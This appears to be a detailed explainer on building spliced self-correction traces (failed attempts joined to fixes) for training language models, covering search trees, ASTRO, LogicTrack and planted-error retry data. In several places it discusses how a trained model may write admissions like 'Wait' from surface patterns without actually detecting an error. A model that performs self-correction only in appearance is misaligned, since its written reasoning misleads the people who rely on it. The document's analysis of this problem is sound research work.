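# Synthetic self-correction traces: training language models on failed attempts joined to fixes

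## What a spliced self-correction trace is

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Given a problem, most current models write out some working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The chain of thought often changes course partway. For example, a model may write a few lines of calculation, then "Wait, that's not right", then a different calculation.

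Some models pick up this habit from deliberately constructed training data. A spliced trace joins a failed attempt at a problem, a sentence admitting the failure, and a correct solution. It is called spliced because the parts did not come from a single run of one model. These traces are meant to teach models to notice and repair their own mistakes, but it is an open question whether models learn to do this or only learn to write the admission.

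Models learn from spliced traces through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training to reproduce example texts. At each position in the text, SFT raises the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL) often follows, and a short round of SFT before it is called a warm-up or, in many papers, a "cold start". In RL, the model writes its own solutions and a checker grades the final answer. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on a reasoning model, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and for programming problems the checker runs test cases. A solution that goes wrong and then recovers can therefore pass, as a clean one can. The report presents this as an advantage, since penalizing every wrong step would also discourage the trial and error that teaches a model to recover.

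### One trace, taken apart

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number at most once, to reach a target. A program can check any answer immediately, but there are many ways to go wrong. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, count four possible operations for each pair of remaining numbers. With four numbers, that gives 24 first moves, 12 second moves and 4 last moves, or 1,152 sequences.

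Take the numbers 2, 5, 6 and 8 and the target 38. A spliced trace for this puzzle might run as follows.

| Part | Text | Where builders get it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | 8 × 6 = 48. 48 − 5 = 43. 43 − 2 = 41. | A dead end in a search program, a mistake inserted into a correct solution, or a wrong solution from a model |
| Reflection phrase | Wait, 41 is not 38. Let me go back to 48. | A fixed sentence, or a language model that knows the attempt failed |
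| Fix | 5 × 2 = 10. 48 − 10 = 38. | The search program, the original correct solution, or a model that continues from the failure |

Every line of arithmetic in this failed attempt is correct. The attempt fails only because it has used all the numbers and reached 41 instead of the target. Its first step was good, so the trace returns to 48 rather than to the beginning. Returning to an earlier step and continuing differently is called a backtrack.

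Other traces contain a false step. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, built theirs from long multiplications. In the working for 1234 × 5678, one correct line adds 9872 and 86380 to get 96252. Their program changed the sum to 106252, as if someone had carried a digit wrongly, then added "Ah! I made a mistake" and the original correct line. A mistake that the data builder inserts is a planted error, and one that the trained model makes by itself is an own error, usually called an "on-policy error" in papers. A model may be trained on thousands of planted errors and still make own errors of a different kind.

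Builders can avoid that mismatch by starting from the model's real failures. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) keeps the opening of a solution in which the model went wrong and joins it to a new continuation that recovers. *ReTerm* (2026), which concerns models that type commands into a computer terminal, restores the state in which a weaker "student" model failed and has a stronger "teacher" model continue from there. Real failures are harder to collect in bulk, though. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a project on reasoning about sound, started from 50,000 questions. One sampling run with the model's own wrong answers yielded 4,100 usable traces after checking, while having another model write wrong reasoning on purpose yielded 31,400.

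There is an obvious danger in training a model on text that contains mistakes, namely that it learns to make them. The usual remedy is loss masking, which leaves the failed attempt in the text but does not train the model to produce it. In slightly simplified notation, the quantity that training minimises in *Reflective Recovery* is

$$-\big[\log P(r_1 \mid q, f) + \log P(r_2 \mid q, f, r_1) + \cdots + \log P(r_n \mid q, f, r_1, \ldots, r_{n-1})\big]$$

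Here $q$ is the problem, $f$ is the failed attempt, $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ are the tokens of the recovery, and $P$ is the probability the model gives a token after reading everything to the right of the bar. The failed attempt appears only to the right of the bar, so the model reads it but the sum does not count its tokens. In the Countdown trace, the sum would begin at "Wait". *ReTerm* likewise counts only the teacher's tokens, and Wu and colleagues mask the planted step.

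The reflection phrase is written after the attempt is known to have failed. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the prompt states that a language model's previous steps were incorrect and instructs it to reflect on why. The model that later trains on the finished text does not receive this information. It can predict the word "Wait" by comparing 41 with 38, or from a much simpler pattern, such as an admission of error tending to follow the third line of arithmetic in this kind of text. Either approach would reduce the training loss.

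### Why people build such data

Language models are usually taught mathematics from finished solutions, which leave out the failed attempts. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution fits in a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of the 600 or more contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work. The solution is easy to find online, but almost nobody has written down how the standard tools fail. Text that shows people changing course is rare even in mathematical collections. For *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had a language model read 200,000 documents from two such collections and found that backtracking and checking appeared infrequently.

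Adding the failures back can help a good deal, at least on small puzzles. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 4×4 Sudoku traces that included failed branches and an explicit backtracking action. The best version solved 82% of a mixed set of puzzles and 66% of an expert set, compared with 65% and 48% for the same model trained only on correct solutions. Sudoku has firm rules and clear dead ends, so it is close to an ideal task for backtracking.

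A second motive is that early mistakes compound. If each step of a fifty-step solution is right 98% of the time and errors are never repaired, only 36% of solutions will be free of errors. Wu and colleagues compare this to a self-driving system trained only on correct driving. On a real road, its small deviations added up until the car straddled the lane boundary, because the training data held almost no guidance on getting back to the middle. The engineers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back. Planting an error in a chain of thought is meant to teach a language model to recover in a similar way.

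The third motive is that RL can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time. Gandhi and colleagues gave identical RL training on Countdown to two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked far more often than Llama. When they first trained Llama on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been asked to demonstrate these habits, Llama matched Qwen after the same RL. Training Llama first on meaningless filler of the same length did not help, which rules out the explanation that it merely needed more room to write.

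Surprisingly, a warm-up on demonstrations with wrong final answers worked equally well, so warm-up data could be less expensive to produce. The result also suggests that the warm-up teaches a habit of trying again, which need not involve any skill at finding errors. A single model wrote each demonstration from start to finish, so the demonstrations were not spliced. The experiment therefore supports warming a model up with backtracking text in general, but it doesn't test whether splicing is a good way to make that text.

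A warm-up is not always necessary either. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write the program behind a chart, taught a 7-billion-parameter model to self-correct using RL alone, with a performance loss of around 1%. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) found a larger gap on questions about images. Adding a warm-up before RL raised the score from 71.98 to 74.92 on one benchmark and from 75.34 to 83.83 on another. But that warm-up also taught the model to call image tools in the required format, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning to self-correct. A model family that already backtracks, such as Qwen, presumably has less to gain from a warm-up.

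### From correction pairs to warm-up data

The idea is older than reasoning models. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to \[Self-\]Correct*, used two models, a generator that writes a draft and a corrector that rewrites it. To train the corrector, they sampled many outputs for each problem and paired worse ones with better ones, favouring pairs with a large improvement and a small change in the text. In one example, a word problem about the hours someone spends grooming dogs, the draft program gives the answer in minutes and the corrector adds a division by 60. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the share of correct answers rose from 8.57% to 21.26%. It reached 24.22% when the corrector saw only wrong drafts, and some of that difference must come from correct drafts that the corrector had otherwise spoiled. The corrector rewrites whatever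 draft it receives, without any words of doubt between the draft and the fix.

Two years later researchers began to put the failure and the recovery into one text, as in *Stream of Search*, where a single string records a whole search, including its dead ends. Interest grew sharply after September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI did not publish its method, and a later revision of *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) still lists the technical details of the o-series as undisclosed. Groups trying to reproduce o1 therefore had to make their own long chains of thought. Some searched a tree of solution steps and added the reflections afterwards, as in the "journey learning" of Huang and colleagues.

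The same group soon found an easier method, distillation, which means training on text from a stronger model. After training on tens of thousands of examples from o1, their 72-billion-parameter model solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, while o1-preview solved 12. Huang and colleagues added that many groups were doing this without saying so. A distilled chain of thought is not a spliced trace, though it may be full of "wait" and "but", because one model produced it in one run.

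By early 2025, reflective text of either origin was usually introduced in the warm-up. Xiang and colleagues proposed SFT on written-out searches, followed by RL. *Kimi k1.5* describes a small warm-up set, made by prompting, that demonstrates evaluation and reflection among other habits. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) reports tens of thousands of warm-up examples and credits them with giving the model an initial awareness of errors and the basics of repeated correction. Neither description mentions joining failed attempts to fixes. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) uses 45,000 warm-up examples, built from about 40,000 mathematics problems, to teach the model to analyse and correct its own errors before RL begins.

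Some reports on released models disclose data of this kind. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the fullest account. The model's developers added the data in midtraining, a stage between the main training on general text and the later fine-tuning. The data includes tasks called "math error recovery" and "code error recovery". OpenAI's o4-mini first annotated each problem with notes that included common pitfalls, and then o4-mini and GPT-4.1 wrote reasoning that makes a mistake and recovers from it. The mistakes therefore come from a stronger model's predictions of what might go wrong, not from Olmo's own attempts. In small trial runs, the wider collection that includes these tasks raised scores on a mathematics benchmark by about 14 points. Error recovery is only one of seven mathematical tasks in that collection, so its share of the gain is unknown.

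*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates apps on real devices. Its training records come closer to a true splice because they contain a student's errors, a teacher's judgement of each error, and the teacher's recovery.

### Three claims to keep apart

When a developer reports that a model "self-corrects", the phrase can cover three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the model writes words that express doubt, which anyone can test by counting them. Spliced traces directly train the model to write these words, so the count should rise after training regardless of what else the model learns.

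A stronger claim is that a wrong answer becomes right. In the Countdown puzzle, the model reaches 41, continues, and ends at 38. Users care about this outcome, but it can happen without the model detecting an error. A model that always starts again after three lines of arithmetic will sometimes reach the target just because it gets a second try. It will also abandon some correct answers.

The most demanding claim is that the model wrote "Wait" because it detected that 41 is not 38, and would not have written it otherwise. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a language model to sort self-corrections into those that follow a clear, explicit sign of trouble and those that rest on suspicion. But the sorting relies on the written text, and a model trained on spliced traces has been trained to write lines like "41 is not 38" in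 the right sort of place. A firmer check is to keep the same four numbers and three lines of arithmetic but change the target to 41, so that the attempt succeeds. A model that compares its result with the target should then stop, while one that has learned only where "Wait" tends to appear in the training data will still write it.

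## Building traces from search trees

One way to collect failed attempts is to search for a solution and record the search, usually as a tree. The problem is the root, each branch from the root is a possible first step, and each of those branches splits into possible second steps. The points where branches split or end are called nodes, and every path ends at an answer or a dead end.

In the Countdown puzzle from the previous section, the root holds the numbers 2, 5, 6 and 8. Multiplying 8 by 6 leads to a node holding 48, 2 and 5. The failed path to 41 and the successful path to 38 split at that node.

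A language model trains on a single sequence of text, so the builder has to flatten the tree, a step called linearization. The builder picks some of the paths and writes them one after another, returning to an earlier node between paths. For the puzzle, the sequence goes down through 48 to 41, back to 48, and on to 38. The builder must decide which branches count as failures and which node each return goes to, and projects differ mainly in how they make these two choices.

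### A solver's search written out as text

An ordinary program can search for solutions to a puzzle with fixed rules. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues used 12 simple solvers for the puzzle Countdown. Some searched depth first, following one path to its end before trying another. The others searched breadth first, trying several first steps, then several second steps from each, before going deeper. All of them used a rough score to decide which branches to keep, such as the distance between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers.

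The solver writes a line for each step, including jumps between branches, such as "Moving to Node #0,4". In one published trace, the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target is 18. The solver lists five possible first operations, then five possible second operations for each of those. It then returns to the first pair it found, 30 and 12, subtracts, and records that it has reached the goal. The trace contains 31 operations, while the solution needs three.

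A breadth-first solver follows a fixed procedure and moves to the next node whether or not the last one looked promising, so these jumps are not acknowledgments of mistakes. The only test in the text is whether the number reached equals the target. A single run of one program produces the whole string, so a stream of search is not strictly a spliced trace. Later projects kept the search tree but spliced parts of it together to make their traces.

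Only 57.1% of the 500,000 runs reached the target, because a solver that discards low-scoring branches can discard the one it needs. Gandhi and colleagues trained two identical 250-million-parameter models from scratch, one on all the runs, including the failed ones, and the other on the same problems with only the correct steps, which they call optimal paths. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems. The model trained on optimal paths solved 25.73%, even though it had seen about 75% more correct solutions.

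The scoring helps explain this gap, because a problem counted as solved if the correct path appeared anywhere in the model's text. The model trained on searches could try dozens of combinations, while the other wrote out only one solution. The experiment shows that a language model can carry out a search in writing, including the bookkeeping, with about two arithmetic errors per trace. It provides little evidence about whether the model can tell a bad step from a good one, because a model can succeed at Countdown by trying many combinations and comparing each result with the target.

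When Gandhi and colleagues trained the model again on its own successful searches, or used reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by another 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original solver run had failed. They also solved about 4% of a sample that none of the 12 solvers could solve, so the models were not simply replaying the solvers' procedures.

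Writing out a whole search quickly becomes impractical. With five starting numbers instead of four, a trace can run to 60,000 tokens. Most problems also have no solver to imitate.

### Journey learning

A mathematics problem stated in words has no fixed list of legal moves, so a language model has to propose the steps and something else has to judge them. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) built search trees this way for their "journey learning" in the first part of *O1 Replication Journey*.

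A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model is first fine-tuned to write solutions as numbered lines, with one step per line. It then generates several possible next lines from each step, which creates a tree. With three options at each step, the tenth level alone would have 59,049 steps, so a second model judges the new steps after each level, and only a few that pass are extended.

The quality of the traces depends on the judge's accuracy. Qin and colleagues compared several judges on two sets of solutions with labelled steps, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect judge and falls with both missed errors and false alarms. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.855 on one set and 0.880 on the other. Math-shepherd, which gives each step a probability of being correct, reached only 0.734 and struggled on difficult problems. The team chose o1-mini, which gives both a verdict and a reason for each step.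 Its scores are good but not perfect, so some traces will probably contain retractions of correct steps.

To turn a tree into a sequence, the builder marks a path that leads to the correct answer and walks down it from the root. At each node on this path, the builder may take one detour into a wrong branch, following it to its end and choosing at random wherever it splits, then returning to the correct path. The limit of one detour per node keeps failed attempts from taking up too much of the trace.

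Joining the steps gives a rough draft in which o1-mini's explanation follows each wrong step. Models trained on these drafts did poorly. Qin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each draft to read smoothly while keeping every wrong step, reflection and correction.

They made only 327 of these texts. For comparison, they trained otherwise identical models on 327 clean solutions from the same trees. They repeated the comparison with two starting models, which had been fine-tuned on different data. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, training on the journey texts instead of the clean solutions raised the score from 38.6% to 47.0% for one starting model and from 34.8% to 42.8% for the other.

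This is a big effect for so few examples, but backtracking may not explain all of it. The journey texts are longer than the clean solutions, and they contain explanations by o1-mini and prose by GPT-4o, which are both much stronger than the model being trained. Qin and colleagues do not describe rewriting the clean solutions in a similar way. Some of the gain could therefore come from ordinary distillation. They also tested only one 7-billion-parameter base model.

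One published output shows how a model can repair an answer without finding its mistake. The problem asks for a + b, where a and b are unknown coefficients in a product of two polynomials. The trained model makes a slip in one equation and gets a = −3.5 instead of −3. It substitutes this into a second equation, gets −16 = −10 − 7, and wrongly writes that this checks. A third equation gives 6 = 7. This time the model notices the contradiction, writes "Wait a second", and solves the third equation for a directly, which leads it to the right answer, a + b = −1, without ever identifying the faulty line.

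### ASTRO: growing the tree

In *ASTRO*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They chose Meta's Llama 3 models because many other attempts to build reasoning models had started from models that already showed reflective behaviour, which made it harder to see what the training data contributed.

They built their trees with Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play Go. It spends most of its effort on branches that have gone well so far but sometimes tries neglected ones. Each round begins at the root and moves down the tree, at each node taking the step with the highest value of

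$$Q(S,a) + c \cdot P(a \mid S)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(S)}}{1 + N(S,a)}$$

Here $S$ is the solution so far and $a$ is a possible next step. $Q(S,a)$ is the average success so far after taking $a$, and $P(a \mid S)$ is the probability the language model gives to $a$. $N(S)$ is the number of times the search has visited $S$, and $N(S,a)$ is the number of times it has taken $a$ from there. The constant $c$, which Kim and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search explores.

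Suppose the search has visited a node nine times. Step A has a success score of 0.60, a probability of 0.30 and five visits, so its total is 0.60 + 0.30 × 3/6 = 0.75. Step B has a success score of 0.50, a probability of 0.20 and one visit, so its total is 0.50 + 0.20 × 3/2 = 0.80. The search takes step B because it has visited that step fewer times.

When the search reaches a node it has not yet extended, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct writes 8 possible next steps. From each step, the model completes the solution 16 times, and a checker compares the final answer of each completion, called a rollout, with the known answer. A step from which 12 of the 16 rollouts succeed gets a score of 0.75.

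The search then passes these scores back up the tree. If step $a$ turns $S$ into the longer solution $S'$, its new value is

$$Q(S,a) = \frac{\sum_i Q(S',a_i)\,N(S',a_i) + R(S')}{\sum_i N(S',a_i) + 1}$$

where $R(S')$ is the rollout score of $S'$ and the $a_i$ are the steps tried from there. This is an average over everything found beneath the step, weighted by visits. Kim and colleagues ran 32 rounds per problem, which allows up to 32 × 8 × 16 = 4,096 completed solutions for each tree.

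The score measures whether the model tends to finish well from a given step, not whether the step is true, so a false statement that the model usually ignores or repairs will score highly.

### ASTRO: from tree to text

Kim and colleagues sorted the finished paths by whether the final answer was right. Because a right answer can come from a lucky guess, they had the Llama model judge the reasoning in each successful solution eight times, and they kept a solution only if all eight verdicts were positive. From each tree they then drew one of these correct endpoints and up to two wrong endpoints whose answers differed from each other, so that the trained model would learn not to repeat a failed answer.

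The next step is to merge the paths. In Kim and colleagues' example, node 68 holds a wrong final answer and node 96 holds the right one. The two paths are the same up to node 16, their last common ancestor. The merged sequence runs from the root through node 16 to node 68, returns to node 16, and continues to node 96, so the shared steps appear only once. If two paths share only the root, the trace starts again from the beginning.

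Node 16 is a safe place to return to because a correct solution passes through it, but the reasoning may have gone wrong several lines later. If the first steps from node 16 toward node 68 were correct, returning to node 16 discards them along with the error. Every failed branch also runs to a final answer before the trace backtracks, so the traces contain examples of reconsidering a finished answer but none of stopping partway through a calculation that has gone wrong.

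The Llama model then rewrites the sequence as prose, one step at a time, with instructions to add nothing and leave nothing out. Where the sequence returns to an earlier step, a fixed question expressing doubt comes first, and the model then adds a sentence naming the step to go back to. The same question also follows some good steps, where the answer is that the step is fine. In one example from the prompt, a solution to a problem about two spheres correctly finds that the smaller one has a volume of 36π, then gets its radius wrong. The added sentence goes back to the point where the solution found the volume.

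Kim and colleagues began with about 20,700 trees, of which about 14,000 contained at least one correct solution that passed the quality check. They wrote out 105,000 solutions from these trees and selected 36,100 for training.

| Source of problems | Trees | Usable trees | Training solutions without backtracking | Training solutions with backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH training set | 6,912 | 6,118 (89%) | 5,838 | 6,698 |
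| AMC and AIME competitions | 2,480 | 1,812 (73%) | 1,746 | 4,012 |
| Art of Problem Solving forum | 11,329 | 6,069 (54%) | 4,706 | 13,067 |
| Total | 20,721 | 13,999 (68%) | 12,290 | 23,777 |

The aim was one clean solution and three with backtracking for each problem. The forum problems averaged 2.8 backtracking solutions, but the MATH problems averaged only slightly more than one, presumably because the model seldom got them wrong. Tree search therefore yields few backtracking traces for problems that are too easy to produce many failures or too hard to produce many successes.

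The traces contain about 18,700 returns to an intermediate step and 8,200 complete restarts, though restarts outnumber returns in the MATH portion. Roughly three in ten backtracks therefore demonstrate starting over, which requires no judgement about which step was at fault.

### ASTRO: results and a control without backtracking

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these solutions for one pass through the data. They did not use loss masking, so the training also taught the model to produce the failed branches. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 8,700 problems, chosen because the fine-tuned model solved them at least 1% but less than 75% of the time.

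Llama 3.3, which wrote the traces, is a stronger model from the same family as the model trained on them. The failures were therefore not the trained model's own errors, and copying good solutions from Llama 3.3 could alone have raised its scores. To check this, Kim and colleagues trained a control model on the same problems, with the same number of solutions from the same trees but without reflection or backtracking. They then gave the control the same reinforcement learning.

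| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
| Fine-tuned without backtracking | 65.8 | 45.2 | 16.7 |
| Fine-tuned with backtracking (ASTRO) | 69.6 | 51.9 | 16.3 or 13.3 |
| Without backtracking, after RL | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
| With backtracking (ASTRO), after RL | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

After RL, ASTRO solved more problems than the control on all three tests, by 2.0, 3.9 and 2.9 percentage points. Its average score across the tests was also higher throughout the RL run, so the final lead is less likely to be due to chance. But most of the improvement does not depend on backtracking. ASTRO gained 16.0, 26.9 and 20.0 points over the original model, and the control achieved more than 85% of each gain.

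The remaining advantage is small for tests of this size. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 2.9 points is less than one problem per attempt, although averaging over 16 attempts reduces the noise. Each RL run took about ten days on 256 processors, and the comparison uses one run of each kind.

The AIME score after fine-tuning is also uncertain because the main results table in *ASTRO* gives 16.3, while the table comparing it with the control gives 13.3 for a model of the same name. ASTRO roughly matches the control if the score is 16.3 and trails it by more than three points if it is 13.3. Either way, the backtracking data gave no advantage on AIME until RL.

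ASTRO also wrote longer answers than the control, averaging about 6,000 tokens on the training problems by the end of RL, compared with about 2,000. A longer answer leaves room for several attempts, so ASTRO's lead might come from trying more often rather than from noticing mistakes. Majority voting, where each model answers eight times and the most common answer counts, gives a rough check. It shrinks ASTRO's lead from 3.9 points to 1.0 on AMC and from 2.9 to 1.7 on AIME, so extra attempts close part of the gap.

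Kim and colleagues also tested the model at many points during RL and found that its average number of backtracks rose along with its scores. The correlations were 0.816, 0.851 and 0.854 on the three tests, which they regard as a strong indication that more frequent backtracking helps. But these measurements all come from one training run, during which many things changed together. The number of tokens in the answers correlated with the scores about as strongly, at 0.858, 0.836 and 0.833. To separate the causes, one would have to take the model at a single point in training and change how often it backtracks. That experiment could also help show how many backtracks are best.

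The published outputs fit the way the traces were made. In one AIME problem, someone walks nine kilometres at different speeds and stops at a coffee shop. The fine-tuned model sets up the right equations but makes a mistake in the algebra and finds a speed of 10.81 kilometres per hour. It checks its work right after the mistake but misses it, and continues to a final answer of 237.84 minutes. It recovers only after giving that answer, when it goes back to an early step and gets the correct 204 on the second attempt.

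In another output, the model after RL has to find the sum of the squares of a list of numbers, which is 236. It reaches 242, restarts from the beginning, reaches 242 again, and then goes back once more. It repeats the wrong answer even though a rule barred repeated wrong answers from the training data.

ASTRO also failed on the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model's chains of thought grew so long during training that its scores collapsed, and Kim and colleagues report no results for it.

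### Choosing where to return

A simpler way to build a trace would be to join any wrong solution to a problem with any right one. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways to construct the data that prepares a model to backtrack. One follows an earlier method, RISE, in which a model makes successive attempts at a problem. The other uses two paths that share the same opening steps. The trace follows the wrong path, returns to the shared steps, and continues along the right path. ASTRO's merge at node 16 has the same shape.

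A shared prefix should give data that a model can fit more easily. Two unrelated solutions may use different methods and symbols, so little in the failed attempt helps the model predict the successful one. When the trace returns to a shared prefix, the new steps use quantities already in the text. The model can then reduce its training loss by following the problem, with less need to memorize the example. Qu and colleagues note that fine-tuning on search traces unfamiliar to the base model can lead to memorization.

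A shared prefix is useful only if the model can finish the problem from there. Qu and colleagues define a quantity called progress that measures this. If $c$ is the text so far and $z$ is the next stretch of text, then

$$\text{progress}(z) = J(c, z) - J(c)$$

where $J$ is the probability that the model, made to answer at that point, will answer correctly. Suppose that after a failed attempt the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly, and that going back to step 3 and trying again raises this to 50%. The progress is 0.3. A return to a step that already contains the mistake would bring little progress or none.

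During training, the method rewards progress as well as a correct final answer. A model can then earn credit for a useful return to an earlier step, whereas ordinary RL rewards every part of a successful answer equally, including pointless returns. With Llama 3.1 models trained to backtrack, the method was 1.6 to 1.7 times as token-efficient as two standard training methods. That figure reflects both the reward and the starting data, so it does not isolate the effect of the return point.

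The same idea could improve how traces are built. ASTRO's search already estimates how often the model succeeds from each node, but its merge always returns to the fork instead of using these estimates to choose where to return. A builder could follow the failed path, find where the success rate drops sharply, and return to the node just before the drop. That would keep more of the good work and put the return closer to the mistake.

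### Using a logic solver to mark the bad steps

Success rates and judgements by language models are indirect signs that a step is wrong. In formal logic, a program can check the step itself. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to build backtracking traces for problems that ask whether a claim follows from a set of premises.

The reasoning model writes each step in a fixed format that lists the premises and any background knowledge it uses, followed by a new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the step into logical formulas. The Z3 solver then adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the conclusion follows. For example, "every yumpus is not cold" and "Alex is a yumpus" contradict "Alex is cold", so the solver accepts that Alex is not cold.

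Each step's score combines the solver's result with a check that the step is faithful to the original premises. Steps that the solver cannot decide get partial credit. If the score is too low, the model tries the step again with a short explanation of what failed. The search turns back at the first step that fails the check, while ASTRO's traces turn back only after a complete wrong answer.

Hu and colleagues build each training trace from the accepted steps up to some point, a step the search rejected there, a special backtrack token, and the accepted continuation, in that order. They keep a rejected step only if everything before it matches the accepted path, so that the trace contains one local mistake rather than a whole line of bad reasoning. The resulting training set has about 6,000 examples, including some clean solutions.

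The solver makes the marking more rigorous but not infallible. A language model still does the translation into logic, and a bad translation can make a correct step fail. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether a step is faithful to the premises.

Fine-tuning on these traces raised average accuracy across eight sets of reasoning problems from 55.1% to 68.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 49.6% to 63.1% for a Mistral model, and from 66.3% to 71.2% for a Qwen model. For Qwen, Hu and colleagues also trained a control on data without backtracking. On every set of problems, a smaller share of steps failed verification in the model trained with backtracking than in the control, so the backtracking examples helped in a way that clean solutions did not.

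The fine-tuned models gave more correct answers than the original models, but their individual steps were no more reliable. For Llama, the average share of steps that the solver could not verify was about 42% before fine-tuning and 43% after it. For Mistral it rose from 38% to 46%, and for Qwen it hardly changed. When the solver still checked each step as the Llama model wrote it, the share fell to 19%. The fine-tuned models had not learned to reject bad steps as the solver does.

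Hu and colleagues measure step quality partly with a score that credits each correct answer in proportion to its verified steps. The score rose for all three models after fine-tuning, but it rises whenever a model answers more questions correctly, even if its steps are no sounder than before. The increase therefore doesn't show whether the models learned to check their reasoning.

Two published examples show how the trained Qwen model uses its backtrack token. In one, it has to decide whether Alex is cold. It wrongly argues from Alex being dull, backtracks, and then follows the premises to the right conclusion. In the other, it has to decide whether Sally is bitter. It first concludes that Sally is not opaque, then backtracks and takes a more useful route. The discarded conclusion was irrelevant but followed from the premises, so a solver checking only for logical validity would have accepted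 it.

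## Building traces by planting errors in correct solutions

Search trees take a lot of compute to grow, and many of ASTRO's gave no usable trace. A method that needs less compute starts from a correct solution. The builder inserts a wrong step, adds a reflection phrase or a special token, and then restores the original step. The builder already knows where the mistake is and how to fix it, so nobody has to search for the mistake or judge whether the fix is right.

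### Retry data

In the most controlled study of this method, *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on grade-school math problems generated by a program. They avoided using a language model to plant the errors because they doubted it would be reliable. In one of their trials, GPT-4o made no correction even after they told it which line was wrong.

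Each problem defines some quantities in terms of others, and each sentence of the solution computes one quantity. In one problem, the goal is to find how many backpacks Central High has. Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High equals the sum of those two numbers. The solution's steps are 17, then 13, then 17 + 13 = 7. The sum is 7 because all arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small so that failures come from the reasoning and not the calculation.

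The most common mistake on these problems is to start defining a quantity before computing the ones it depends on. Once a model has written "Define Central High's Film Studio as", it cannot erase those words.

Retry data shows this mistake and a way out of it. Before each sentence of a correct solution, the program may insert the opening of a premature sentence, followed by a special backtrack token. For example, the text might begin to define the film studio's school daypacks, backtrack, and then define the messenger backpacks correctly. The program inserts an error with a fixed probability $p$, then another with the same probability, and so on, so the average number of planted errors per sentence is

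$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \cdots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This comes to one error for every four sentences at $p = 0.2$ and one for every sentence at $p = 0.5$. Each planted error stops before any calculation, so the training text never contains a wrong number.

Ye and colleagues tried error rates from 0.01 to 0.5 and trained every model on the same number of tokens, about 39 billion for the easier set of problems. Planted errors use up tokens, so training at higher rates included fewer problems. Training problems needed at most 15 operations in the easier set and 21 in the harder one, while the longest test problems needed 23 and 32, respectively. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions.

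| Planting rate | 23 operations | 32 operations | Average of all tests | Average with planted errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 77.7 | 84.0 | 91.8 | – |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 86.9 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 0.4 | 90.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | – |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

The model trained on error-free solutions already solved more than 99% of problems of the same length as those in its training data, so nearly all of the gain is on longer ones. Each score is the best of two training runs and two ways of generating the answer, tested on 4,096 problems, so small differences between neighbouring rates are unreliable. But the 16-point improvement on 23-operation problems is too large to dismiss.

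Loss masking made almost no difference to the averages. Training on the planted errors does little harm because they are spread over many possibilities. Suppose two quantities are ready to compute and eight are not. At a planting rate of 0.5, each of the two correct choices appears about 25% of the time and each of the eight wrong ones about 6%. A model that usually writes the most probable continuation will therefore still choose a correct step.

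The trained models rarely backtracked. At a planting rate of 0.2, they averaged fewer than 0.3 backtracks per problem, even on long problems. At a rate of 0.5, the average rose to between two and four, and masking reduced it. The correct solutions remained about as short as possible, with almost no unnecessary quantities.

Fewer than 0.3 backtracks per problem could still account for the gain, since the model trained on error-free solutions failed only about 22% of the 23-operation problems. But the planted errors could also help the model choose better the first time, because each one labels a quantity as not yet ready. Blocking the backtrack token at test time would show how much of the improvement depends on retries.

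### Signs of error inside the model

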